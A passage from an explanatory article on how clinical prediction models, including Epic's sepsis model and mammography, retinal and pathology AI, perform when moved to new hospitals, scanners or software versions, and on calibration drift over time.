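The Michigan researchers instead attributed the gap between their AUROC and Epic's to how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that means little to hospitals or patients. Wong told MedCity News (2021) that the model had learned to identify "which patients will be billed for sepsis".

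Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, the prescription can raise the score, and the model appears to have predicted what the doctor already suspected. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan. They took each patient's highest score up to each of three moments and kept the threshold at 6.

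| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row uses the same hospital, model and threshold. An order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as a sign of treatment, and in 85% of sepsis cases one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Before the first such order, the model ranked patients no better than chance. The model also has less data early in a stay, so scores that reflect doctors' orders may not explain the whole fall in performance.

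The drop from Epic's AUROC to Michigan's therefore does not measure how much worse the model performed because it moved to a new hospital. Some of the drop, perhaps most, might have appeared at the three health systems where Epic built the model if someone had applied Michigan's definition of sepsis there. Consistent with this, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a validation of version 1 elsewhere that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

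The PPV also depends on how much time is allowed between alert and sepsis. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston, again with version 1 and a threshold of 6. The PPV was 7.6% if they counted only sepsis that began within six hours after the alert, and 31.4% if they counted sepsis at any time in the stay. However, in half of the stays with sepsis counted in the 31.4%, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

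Doctors in Houston received alerts in 5% of emergency department visits, whereas the same threshold flagged 18% of hospital stays at Michigan. The populations differ, since most people who visit an emergency department go home. Part of the gap also comes from the software rather than the scores, because in Houston an alert appeared only if somebody opened the patient's chart while the score was high enough.

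### Version 2 at four health systems

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, a large set of decision trees that each hospital can refit to its own records. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Under this definition, a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection and a standard score of organ dysfunction rises by at least two points at about the same time. Researchers infer that doctors suspected an infection from orders for a culture and antibiotics. Epic says in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 health organisations still had version 1.

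*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of version 2 so far. It covers 227,091 encounters (emergency visits and hospital stays) at four health systems. For each system, the researchers found the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases and calculated the other error rates at that threshold.

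| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Prevalence of sepsis after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate at that score | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

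A higher AUROC did not always mean a higher PPV. MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, had the highest AUROC and the lowest false-positive rate, but only 18 sepsis cases per 1,000 encounters. It would get about 11 true alerts and 43 false ones per 1,000 encounters. Oregon's academic hospital, with 64 cases per 1,000, would get about 38 true alerts and 110 false ones, giving it a higher PPV despite far more false alarms.

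Suppose all four hospitals had used a single cutoff. At 14, Michigan would still catch 60% of its cases, and the other three would catch more than 60%, but with higher false-positive rates than those in the table. At 37, Emory would catch 60% and the others less. Michigan would fall furthest below 60%, since 40% of its cases never reached even 14. How much these rates would change depends on how many patients at each hospital score between 14 and 37, but no shared cutoff could give all four the same sensitivity.

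Each system had refitted the model to its own past patients before the study began, so the four hospitals were running somewhat different models. A score of 14 may therefore not mean the same thing at Michigan as at Emory. The spread in cutoffs from 14 to 37 shows that a hospital cannot safely adopt another hospital's cutoff merely because both use version 2, but it does not show what would happen if one fixed model were used at all four hospitals.

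Version 1 better shows how a fixed model performs across sites, because it ran silently on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, nearly twice the spread of version 2's. At 60% sensitivity, its PPV was between 7% and 14%. Version 2 did better at every site. Local refitting may explain why its results also varied less between sites, but Epic had changed the model type, the inputs and the training outcome as well.

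The exclusions make the 60% sensitivity look better than it was. Version 2 gives unreliable scores in the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so on Epic's advice the researchers discarded those scores and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a count. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If the excluded cases count as misses, sensitivity falls from 60% to 42% at Michigan and from 60% to 54% at Emory. Doctors had probably recognised many of these cases, since a case meets Sepsis-3 only if they have ordered a culture and antibiotics. But a hospital that is slow to run blood counts will get less from the model than a fast one, even with identical patients.

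### Why the ranking differs between hospitals

At Emory, 72% of the sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Patients who develop sepsis later in a stay often have other serious illnesses, which can produce the same abnormal vital signs and test results as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes the same pattern in more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, with version 1 doing worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

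Part of this comes from the narrower range of patients, as at the specialist clinic in the blood test example. Dutta and colleagues examined this effect inside a single health system, Mass General Brigham in the north-eastern United States. They used one version 2 model to predict sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency departments, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly every patient is at high risk.

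The cutoff that best balanced sensitivity against false positives also varied, from 9 for all encounters to 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Even a cutoff of 18 flagged 36% of those admitted patients. A hospital that opened or closed a large emergency department would change its mix of patients, and therefore the error rates at any fixed threshold.

### Three definitions of sepsis, one set of scores

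Mass General Brigham trained its version 2 model on about 250,000 of its own encounters from early 2023, then ran it silently on 198,494 new ones from March to August 2024. Dutta and colleagues counted the sepsis cases in the new encounters under three definitions. Sepsis-3 gave 5,832 cases. SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge the quality of hospitals' sepsis care, gave 2,366. The Adult Sepsis Event definition, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use for surveillance and whose criteria include sustained antibiotic treatment, gave 3,881.

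At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 21.2% of encounters, or about 42,000. About 4,800 of these met Sepsis-3, for a PPV of 11.4%. Only 2,366 encounters in the dataset met SEP-1, so the PPV for SEP-1 could not have exceeded 5.6% even if the model had flagged all of them. The paper reports PPVs of 6.8% for SEP-1 and 5.9% for the Adult Sepsis Event, which appear to come from a different cutoff for each definition. At every threshold, the PPV was highest for Sepsis-3.

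The AUROC, however, was highest for SEP-1, at 0.94, compared with 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for the Adult Sepsis Event. If a hospital switched its reports from Sepsis-3 to SEP-1, its AUROC would rise and its PPV would fall by at least half, even with the same scores, threshold and patients. Two hospitals' PPVs are therefore comparable only if both hospitals define sepsis the same way.

Dutta and colleagues found no drift during the study in weekly checks of the AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the PPV across all levels of sensitivity. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study lasted less than six months and neither measure gives the error rates at a particular threshold. The comparison with Epic's own tests is more encouraging, because the PPV at 60% sensitivity was 20%, the top of the range that Epic had found in the three health systems that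 supplied its training data.

### A borrowed model with a borrowed threshold

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a pure transfer of version 2. Three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston silently ran the general version of the model without refitting it to their patients. The researchers used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

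In 31,951 hospital stays, the AUROC was 0.86, the sensitivity was 62% and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. In Epic's internal tests, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.88, and the PPV was 14% to 20% at 60% sensitivity. By these figures, the model and its threshold both performed about as well as they had in Epic's tests, though the paper is a preprint about a single health system.

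The overall figures conceal large differences between age groups at the same threshold:

| Age | Prevalence | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 8.9% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 32% | 14% |

Sepsis was ten times as prevalent in the oldest patients as in the youngest, but PPV was lower in the oldest because the threshold flagged almost a third of those without sepsis.

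About a quarter of the Tufts patients were over 69. Suppose another hospital had the same error rates within each age group, but half of its patients were over 69. It would flag 21 of every 100 stays instead of 14. The PPV would be 14.0%, compared with 14.5% at Tufts, so a hospital that monitored only the PPV would not notice that its staff had 50% more alerts to answer.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

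Tuttle and colleagues calculated the 14.5% PPV by counting each stay as one case. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. They then repeated the analysis, counting each prediction separately. Starting two hours after admission, they checked every hour whether the patient had scored 25 or more in the previous two hours, and whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

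Counting by patient and counting by hourly prediction give different results mostly because alerts repeat. Suppose a patient's score stays above 25 for the 20 hours before sepsis begins. Counted by patient, this is one true alert. Counted by hourly prediction, the first 12 alerts are false because sepsis is still more than eight hours away, and the last eight are true. If another patient's score stays above 25 for 20 hours but sepsis never develops, that is one false alert counted by patient and 20 counted by hourly prediction.

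The AUROC also fell, from 0.86 to 0.62. Counting by patient uses a different period for each group. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm, while patients with sepsis had a median stay of 6.8 days. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this difference makes the model look better than it is. Counting by prediction avoids that problem, but the result then depends on the length of the window.

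The four-system study by Wong and colleagues has a similar gap. At the cutoffs in the table above, the PPV was 13% to 26% by encounter but 2% to 4% for sepsis within four hours of a prediction. The figure a hospital needs depends on how it uses the alert. If a high score puts the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, the PPV by encounter is reasonable. If the score repeatedly pages a nurse, the lower figure is closer to what the nurse experiences.

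Hospitals can silence repeat alerts, as CHARTwatch does for 48 hours, but this can also suppress correct alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the prediction-level AUROC dropped to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Many patients who later developed sepsis had triggered an early alert that counted as false, and the silence then blocked alerts during the hours when they would have counted as true.

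### Sepsis Watch and the pooled evidence

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis by Northwell Health researchers, published in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. The researchers pooled 22 external validations of Epic's prediction models, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model had a mean AUROC of 0.65, below the confidence interval Epic had reported. The models for readmission and end-of-life care also fell below their reported intervals. The deterioration score had the highest AUROC, at 0.79.

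Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, which is a fair point about the pooled sepsis AUROC of 0.65. The search for studies ended in August 2025, before any of the 2026 results for version 2. The average also combines studies with different definitions of sepsis and different rules about which scores to include. At Michigan, changing the rule alone moved the AUROC from 0.47 to 0.87. The pooled figure is good evidence that version 1 performed worse than expected at many hospitals, but it can't show how much of the shortfall came from moving the model to new hospitals.

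Another model, Sepsis Watch, ranked patients by risk nearly as well at a new health system as at the hospital that trained it. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina trained this neural network on its patients from 2014 and 2015. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it, without refitting, on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The visits took place in 2020 and 2021, a period that included the pandemic. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, compared with 0.882 in Duke's internal test and 0.943 in a later group of Duke patients. Several of the researchers work at Duke, and they used stored records rather than live data, so an independent silent trial would be stronger evidence.

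Valan and colleagues chose a threshold for each emergency department. When they fixed sensitivity at 60%, the PPV ranged from 16.3% to 23.9%. When they instead fixed the PPV at 20%, sensitivity ranged from 27% to 76%. The same small standalone department had the lowest figure in both ranges, even though it had the highest AUROC of the four. A low prevalence of sepsis there would explain this combination, as it does at MetroHealth.

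If Summa had required a positive predictive value of 20% everywhere, the model would have missed nearly three-quarters of the sepsis cases in the department where it ranked patients best. Valan and colleagues recommend that each site set its threshold only after a silent trial in which its own clinicians review the patients the model flags.

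## Medical images: new scanners, software versions and screening sites

The sepsis studies could not isolate the effect of a new hospital because patients, definitions and software often changed together. Researchers can come closer to isolating a single cause with medical images, because each image file records which machine and software produced it. They can compare scores from different machines in one screening programme, or from one machine before and after an upgrade. Most of the evidence comes from mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast.

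### How a machine's settings reach the score

A mammography machine presses the breast flat with a paddle and sends X-rays through it to a detector, which measures how many arrive at each point. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes the settings that can change the image. The audit covered 498 machines in the UK. There were seven models, and machines of the same model ran between two and seven different versions of the manufacturer's software.

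One such setting is the dose. If a pixel receives N X-rays on average, the actual count varies by chance by about √N, so the relative noise is 1/√N. The Siemens machines in the audit ran at 80% to 150% of the standard dose. All else being equal, relative noise is 27% lower at the highest dose than at the lowest, which makes it easier to tell specks of calcium, a possible early sign of cancer, from random noise.

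Hardware also affects pixel values. A grid in front of the detector blocks X-rays that scatter inside the breast and would fog the image. Hologic, another manufacturer, has changed the design of its grid, and some Siemens machines leave the grid out for thin breasts and correct for the scatter computationally. Curved and flat paddles compress the breast to different thicknesses near its edges, which changes the brightness there unless the software fully corrects for it.

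The software then turns the raw measurements into an image for radiologists by reducing noise, sharpening edges and adjusting contrast. Hospitals rarely keep the raw measurements, so AI companies build their products on the processed images. For example, a row of pixels might have the values 100, 100, 110, 100, 100, with a faint bright spot in the middle. A simple sharpening filter adds to each pixel the difference between it and the average of its two neighbours. The middle pixel becomes 120 and the pixels on either side of it become 95, so the spot stands out by 25 instead of 10. A network that learned from unsharpened images may give the same breast a higher score after sharpening. Of the four manufacturers compared in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader*, Hologic emphasises sharp features most and Siemens least.

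Tissue slides go through similar steps. A technician cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains the cell nuclei purple and the rest pink, and scans it. A stronger stain, a thicker slice or a different scanner changes the colour of almost every pixel.

Mackenzie and colleagues read the settings from image files without running any AI, so their audit shows how much the settings vary but not how many errors result. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven such parameters, including exposure and compression force. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that the parameters influenced the accuracy of both AI and radiologists.

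### Google's breast-screening system in London

The UK invites women for breast screening every three years. Two readers examine each mammogram, a panel settles disagreements, and the service recalls some women for further tests. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested whether Google's system could replace the second reader. They first ran it on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016, using separate data to choose a threshold for each service.

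The system caught 54% of cancers with a false-positive rate of 5.7%, compared with 44% and 4.8% for the first human reader. Both sensitivities look low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted 1,125 cancers that were found only after the screening visit. The system's sensitivity was 91% for cancers found at screening.

From November 2023 to February 2024, the system ran silently at two of the five services, on 9,266 cases from 12 sites across London. The team again set the thresholds from historical data. After about two weeks, it had no reliable cancer outcomes, so it compared recall rates. The team required the AI's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's, and the expected number of cases going to the panel to stay below 2.5 times the usual number. Both services far exceeded the recall limit, so the team adjusted the thresholds.

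| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI recall rate, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI recall rate, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The adjustment brought service 1 to the two-point limit, but at service 2 the AI's recall rate was still more than five points above the first reader's. This was partly because the first reader's recall rate there fell between the two periods, so the AI would have needed an even higher threshold to stay within the limit.

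In screening, the recall rate is almost the same as the false-positive rate because cancer is rare. Of the 9,266 cases, 73 (0.8%) were cancers. Even if the AI had caught all of them, a recall rate of 12% would mean that it flagged more than 11% of women without cancer, about twice the rate in the older data. A machine that read half a standard deviation too high had about the same effect in the blood test example.

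The AI's ranking was as accurate on the new data as on the old, with a per-breast AUROC of 0.98 in both. Kelly and colleagues followed the new cases for only three months, so a cancer that the AI detected and both readers missed would usually have counted as a false positive. The 73 cancers were also too few to show whether the higher thresholds missed more. At service 1, which had 23 cancers, each missed cancer would lower the estimated sensitivity by more than four percentage points.

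Kelly and colleagues suggest three causes: newer machines, changes in the human readers' behaviour, and a different mix of cases. The machines are the most convincing explanation for the AI's higher recall rate. In the retrospective data, the AI recalled 6.3% of women scanned on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% of those scanned on its successor, the Selenia Dimensions. The second figure is close to the AI's recall rate in London. Readers' behaviour could change the target but not the AI's scores, and cancer was too rare for a change in its prevalence to double the recall rate. More first-time attenders would not have been enough either, because the AI recalled only 7.1% of them in the retrospective data. However, the women scanned on the two Hologic models may have differed in other ways, and image processing may also have changed in the eight years between the old and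 new data.

The retrospective data therefore already showed extra recalls from the newer scanner model. But that model produced only 4% of the mammograms, so the extra recalls raised the overall rate by about 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice without separate results for each machine.

Small samples limit what frequent checks can detect. Service 1 contributed about 470 cases a week after the adjustment, so with a true recall rate of 6.7%, chance alone would produce weekly rates between about 4.4% and 9.0%. The original shift was large enough to see in two weeks, but a drift of one or two percentage points would take longer to detect.

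### A software upgrade in Scotland

A screening service in north-east Scotland provides clearer evidence of cause, because its machines changed on different dates. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial AI system from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 mammograms the service took from 2016 to 2019. All five machines were Selenia Dimensions, a model on which nobody had evaluated Mia before. At the company's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 48% of women, while the service had recalled 5%. Mia's AUROC was nevertheless 0.95.

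Kheiron used part of the local data to choose a higher threshold, but a second problem appeared. Mia's recall rate on four of the machines jumped partway through the data, on a different date for each. Each date matched that machine's software upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8. Monthly recall rates rose from between 8% and 13% before the upgrade to between 24% and 39% after it. Mia had not changed, and the first reader's recall rate barely moved. A change in the women attending is very unlikely to have coincided with the upgrade on all four machines. According to Mackenzie and colleagues, the upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way that was hardly visible to the human eye.

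To correct this, Kheiron set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the mammograms that Kheiron had not used to choose the thresholds, these lowered the recall rate from 48% to 13%. Sensitivity for cancers found at screening fell from 98% to 91%, still above the first reader's 86%. Even with thresholds fitted to the local machines, the AI's recall rate was more than twice the first reader's.

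### Three machines in one Swiss programme

The London rule set a maximum for the AI's recall rate but no minimum, so it would not have caught a mammography machine that made scores too low. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found such a machine in Switzerland, as they report in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. They ran a commercial system, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms taken in 2022 and 2023 at six sites in the canton of St. Gallen. Of the women screened, 130 had cancer, including 15 whose cancers appeared within a year of a clear screening result. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. Blum and colleagues used Youden's index to find the best threshold for all the machines together, which was 23, and then for each type of machine.

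| | Siemens Inspiration | Philips L50 | GE Pristina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 |
| Median score, all women | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 28 | 74 |
| Flagged at the common threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity at 23 | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Threshold for that machine | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
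| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |

On the Philips machines, the common threshold missed 12 of the 35 cancers. It flagged only 5.0% of women, close to the 3.7% that human readers recalled from those machines. As with the low-reading machine in the blood test example, the lower flag rate could have been mistaken for better performance. Differences between the women do not explain the low scores, because the average score was still about 10 points lower on Philips machines than on the other two after adjustment for age, breast density and several other characteristics.

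Separate thresholds reduced the share of women flagged across the programme from 18.6% to 12.7% and caught two more of the 115 cancers found at screening. Both results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Blum and colleagues had too few cancers to split the sample and so chose and tested the thresholds on the same data.

They judged the AI's performance on the Philips machines poor even with a separate threshold, because it still missed 8 of 35 cancers, while the human readers had missed 2. That comparison favours the readers, since most of the cancers are in the data because readers found them. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 85% on Philips and 88% on Siemens, with wide and overlapping confidence intervals. The study therefore clearly shows that Philips images needed a different threshold, but only suggests that the AI's ranking of them was also worse. An executive at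 iCAD, the company behind ProFound AI, said that its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which would explain either problem.

*Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* found a smaller version of the same pattern. The AUROC was 0.93 on one manufacturer's images and 0.92 on another's, but at a threshold of 10, sensitivity was 90% on the first and 82% on the second.

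### Evidence that performance can hold

Mammography AI can still work well when the machine or site changes. In the retrospective study, Google's system caught more cancers than the first reader across all five services, which used different equipment and reading practices. Its results were also similar for Hologic, GE and Siemens machines when grouped by manufacturer. However, its results differed on the newer Hologic scanner model, so a test that includes every manufacturer can still miss differences between models from the same manufacturer.

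*AI for interpreting screening mammograms* describes a model whose sensitivity and specificity were both above 90% on images from several manufacturers. This is encouraging evidence that the model ranks images well, but weaker evidence that its threshold works equally well across manufacturers. Specificity could fall from 96% to 92%, doubling the number of false alarms, and still be above 90%.

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled 14 studies of AI reading mammograms alone, covering 1.2 million examinations. The average AUROC was 0.89, but they estimated that it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. Results varied much less across five non-randomised studies of programmes that had added AI to their normal reading. Those programmes found 22% more cancers on average. Their results may have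 varied less because radiologists could overrule the AI when its threshold was badly placed. Ciurescu and colleagues warn that the groups compared in such studies may have differed in the women screened or the readers, as well as in the use of AI. The pooled increase from three prospective trials was 13%, and it was less certain.

### Eye photographs that the system would not grade

Some image systems check whether an image is good enough to read before they apply the threshold for disease. A change in image quality can therefore disrupt the service even if the disease scores stay accurate. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) saw this happen with a Google system for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, they observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand who photographed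 patients' eyes for the system to grade.

Lighting varied between clinics, and some photographs came out blurred or with dark areas. The system classed some of these as ungradable because the blur might hide signs of disease, though a clinician used to local conditions might have read them anyway. Under the original protocol, every patient with an ungradable photograph went to an eye specialist. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed this rule so that specialists first reviewed the photographs alongside the patients' records. The change spared some patients a journey, a day off work and the worry of a possible false positive.

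An accuracy test that includes only gradable photographs does not show how often photographs are ungradable. An earlier evaluation in Thailand used 25,326 retinal photographs, all of them gradable. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* tested an algorithm on 19,408 photographs from eight types of camera. The algorithm's AUROC was above 0.90 on gradable photographs, but 21% of the photographs were ungradable.

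Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have retinopathy and that the system has a false-positive rate of 5% on gradable photographs. If a fifth of the patients with retinopathy and a fifth of the healthy patients have ungradable photographs, the system wrongly flags 36 of the 720 healthy patients whose photographs it can read. If the clinic also refers everyone with an ungradable photograph, another 180 healthy patients go to the specialist. The false-positive rate for the whole service is then 24% (216 of 900 healthy patients), even though the disease threshold performs as it did in validation.

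### When the ranking fails as well

A pathology model ranked slides less accurately when it moved to a new hospital. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers trained on 547 slides of breast tissue from the public BRACS collection. The classifiers took their inputs from four foundation models, large networks that had already learned general features from millions of tissue images. The researchers set a triage threshold to catch at least 94% of slides with atypical or malignant tissue. Slides scoring below the threshold would count as benign, and on BRACS it correctly cleared about half of the benign slides.

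They then applied the classifiers and threshold unchanged to 118 slides from a hospital in Granada, Spain, which used a different make of scanner. Sensitivity stayed high, but only because the threshold flagged almost every slide. It cleared between 0% and about 7% of the 50 benign slides, depending on the foundation model, so it would have saved the pathologists almost no work. In a second outside collection of 517 cases, the share of benign cases cleared fell from 50% to 22%.

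Ranking accuracy at the hospital depended on the kind of tissue. Malignant slides still scored above the rest about as reliably as before. For benign against atypical slides, the AUROC was only 0.45 to 0.60, whereas Hernandez and colleagues had expected 0.77 to 0.83 after allowing for the hospital's mix of cases. The ranking reversed between usual ductal hyperplasia, a benign overgrowth that doctors monitor, and atypical ductal hyperplasia, which often leads to surgery. The AUROC was 0.21 to 0.41, so the benign condition usually scored higher. That estimate comes from only 19 slides and is very imprecise, but in the second collection the same comparison was also no better than chance.

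Hernandez and colleagues looked for the cause by training a separate classifier to tell which of the two sources a small patch of a slide came from. It identified the source perfectly, even from patches of fat, which are irrelevant to the diagnosis. The benign slides had shifted in almost exactly the direction that separated the two sources. This suggests that their scores rose because of the scanner or slide preparation rather than a difference in the patients' disease.

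Correcting the colours did not reliably help, and in the second collection it reduced the share of benign cases cleared from 22% to 15%. With three of the four foundation models, removing the differences between the two sources from the model's inputs raised the share cleared at the hospital by only two to five percentage points. With the fourth, the gain was larger, but sensitivity fell below 90%.

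The researchers also chose a new threshold using 100 of the hospital's own slides, but this did not restore the performance seen on BRACS. In London and Scotland, a higher threshold could remove many false alarms because most women with cancer still scored above most women without it. At the Granada hospital, the scores of benign and atypical slides largely overlapped, so any threshold low enough to catch the atypical slides also flagged most of the benign ones.

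## Calibration drift over time

A model can also lose accuracy at the hospital where it was developed, because conditions there change. Calibration drift is a growing mismatch, at one site, between the risks a model predicts and what happens to patients. Better treatment lowers the real risk for patients whose records look the same as those of earlier patients. If staff begin to record diabetes more thoroughly, a model that counts diabetes as a risk factor will predict higher risk for people who are no sicker. Family doctors may start to refer milder cases, and the disease can change, as when a new variant of a virus spreads. Doctors who act on a model's warnings can also prevent the outcomes it predicts.

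### What drift does to a cutoff

Suppose doctors act on every predicted risk of 10% or more, and better care then halves everyone's odds of the outcome. A predicted risk of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, but the real odds are now 1 to 18, which is a risk of 1/19, or 5.3%. To act at a real risk of 10%, the doctors have to raise the cutoff to predicted odds of 2 to 9, which is a predicted risk of 2/11, or 18.2%.

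Until somebody raises the cutoff from 10% to 18.2%, the doctors will act on everyone with a predicted risk between those values, although these patients' real risk is below 10%. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% now has a real risk of 5.3%, and under the cost rule, acting at that risk makes sense only if a missed case is 18 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of nine times. If the real odds had doubled instead of halved, a predicted 10% would mean a real risk of 18.2%, and the cutoff would have to fall to 5.3%.

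### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, studied seven models that predicted whether a hospital patient would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They built the models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, then tested them unchanged on each later year through 2012.

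*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes seven models that predicted kidney injury in hospital admissions. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75 while the share of admissions with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and all seven models overestimated the risk. If everyone's odds of kidney injury had fallen by the same proportion and nothing else had changed, a predicted risk of 10% would have corresponded to an actual risk of about 8%, and acting at an actual risk of 10% would have required a cutoff of about 12%. But the patients were also getting older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes. Those changes would normally raise the predictions, so the real gap between predicted and actual risk may have been wider.

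The AUROC held because a general fall in risk worsens calibration but barely changes the order of patients. The ranking gets worse only if risks change unevenly enough to reorder patients.

The regression models, which calculate risk from a weighted sum of the inputs, drifted most. Their overestimates of risk grew over the years, while those of the random forest (an average of many decision trees) and the neural network stayed small. Davis and colleagues linked the general overestimation to the falling rate of kidney injury. The differences between model types appeared when individual inputs became stronger or weaker predictors of injury.

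The same team found a similar pattern for deaths within 30 days of admission. In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018), the neural network stayed calibrated from 2007 to 2013, while the other models lost some of their calibration. But *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) reports that one kind of logistic regression drifted about as little as the random forest, so the advantage isn't unique to machine learning. The procedure for fitting this regression penalises large weights, which makes the model less likely to learn chance patterns in the training data.

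In contrast, the review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression had a calibration slope of about 1 in later periods, while two tree-based methods had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93. These lower slopes may have little to do with time, because a model that fitted its training data too closely also typically has a slope below 1, even on new patients from the same year. Still, a hospital can't assume that a neural network will stay calibrated just because one did in the veterans' hospitals.

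### Heart surgery and the EuroSCORE

The EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery from factors such as age, other illnesses and the type of operation. *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2012) compared its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in England and Wales from 2001 to 2011. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* made the same comparison for older patients in the UK over 15 years.

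| | Predicted risk, first year | Predicted risk, last year | Observed deaths, first year | Observed deaths, last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, 2001 to 2011 | 5.6% | 7.6% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Aged 70 to 79, 15 years | 7.9% | 10.6% | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| Aged 80 and over, 15 years | 14.2% | 15.0% | 8.9% | 4.4% |

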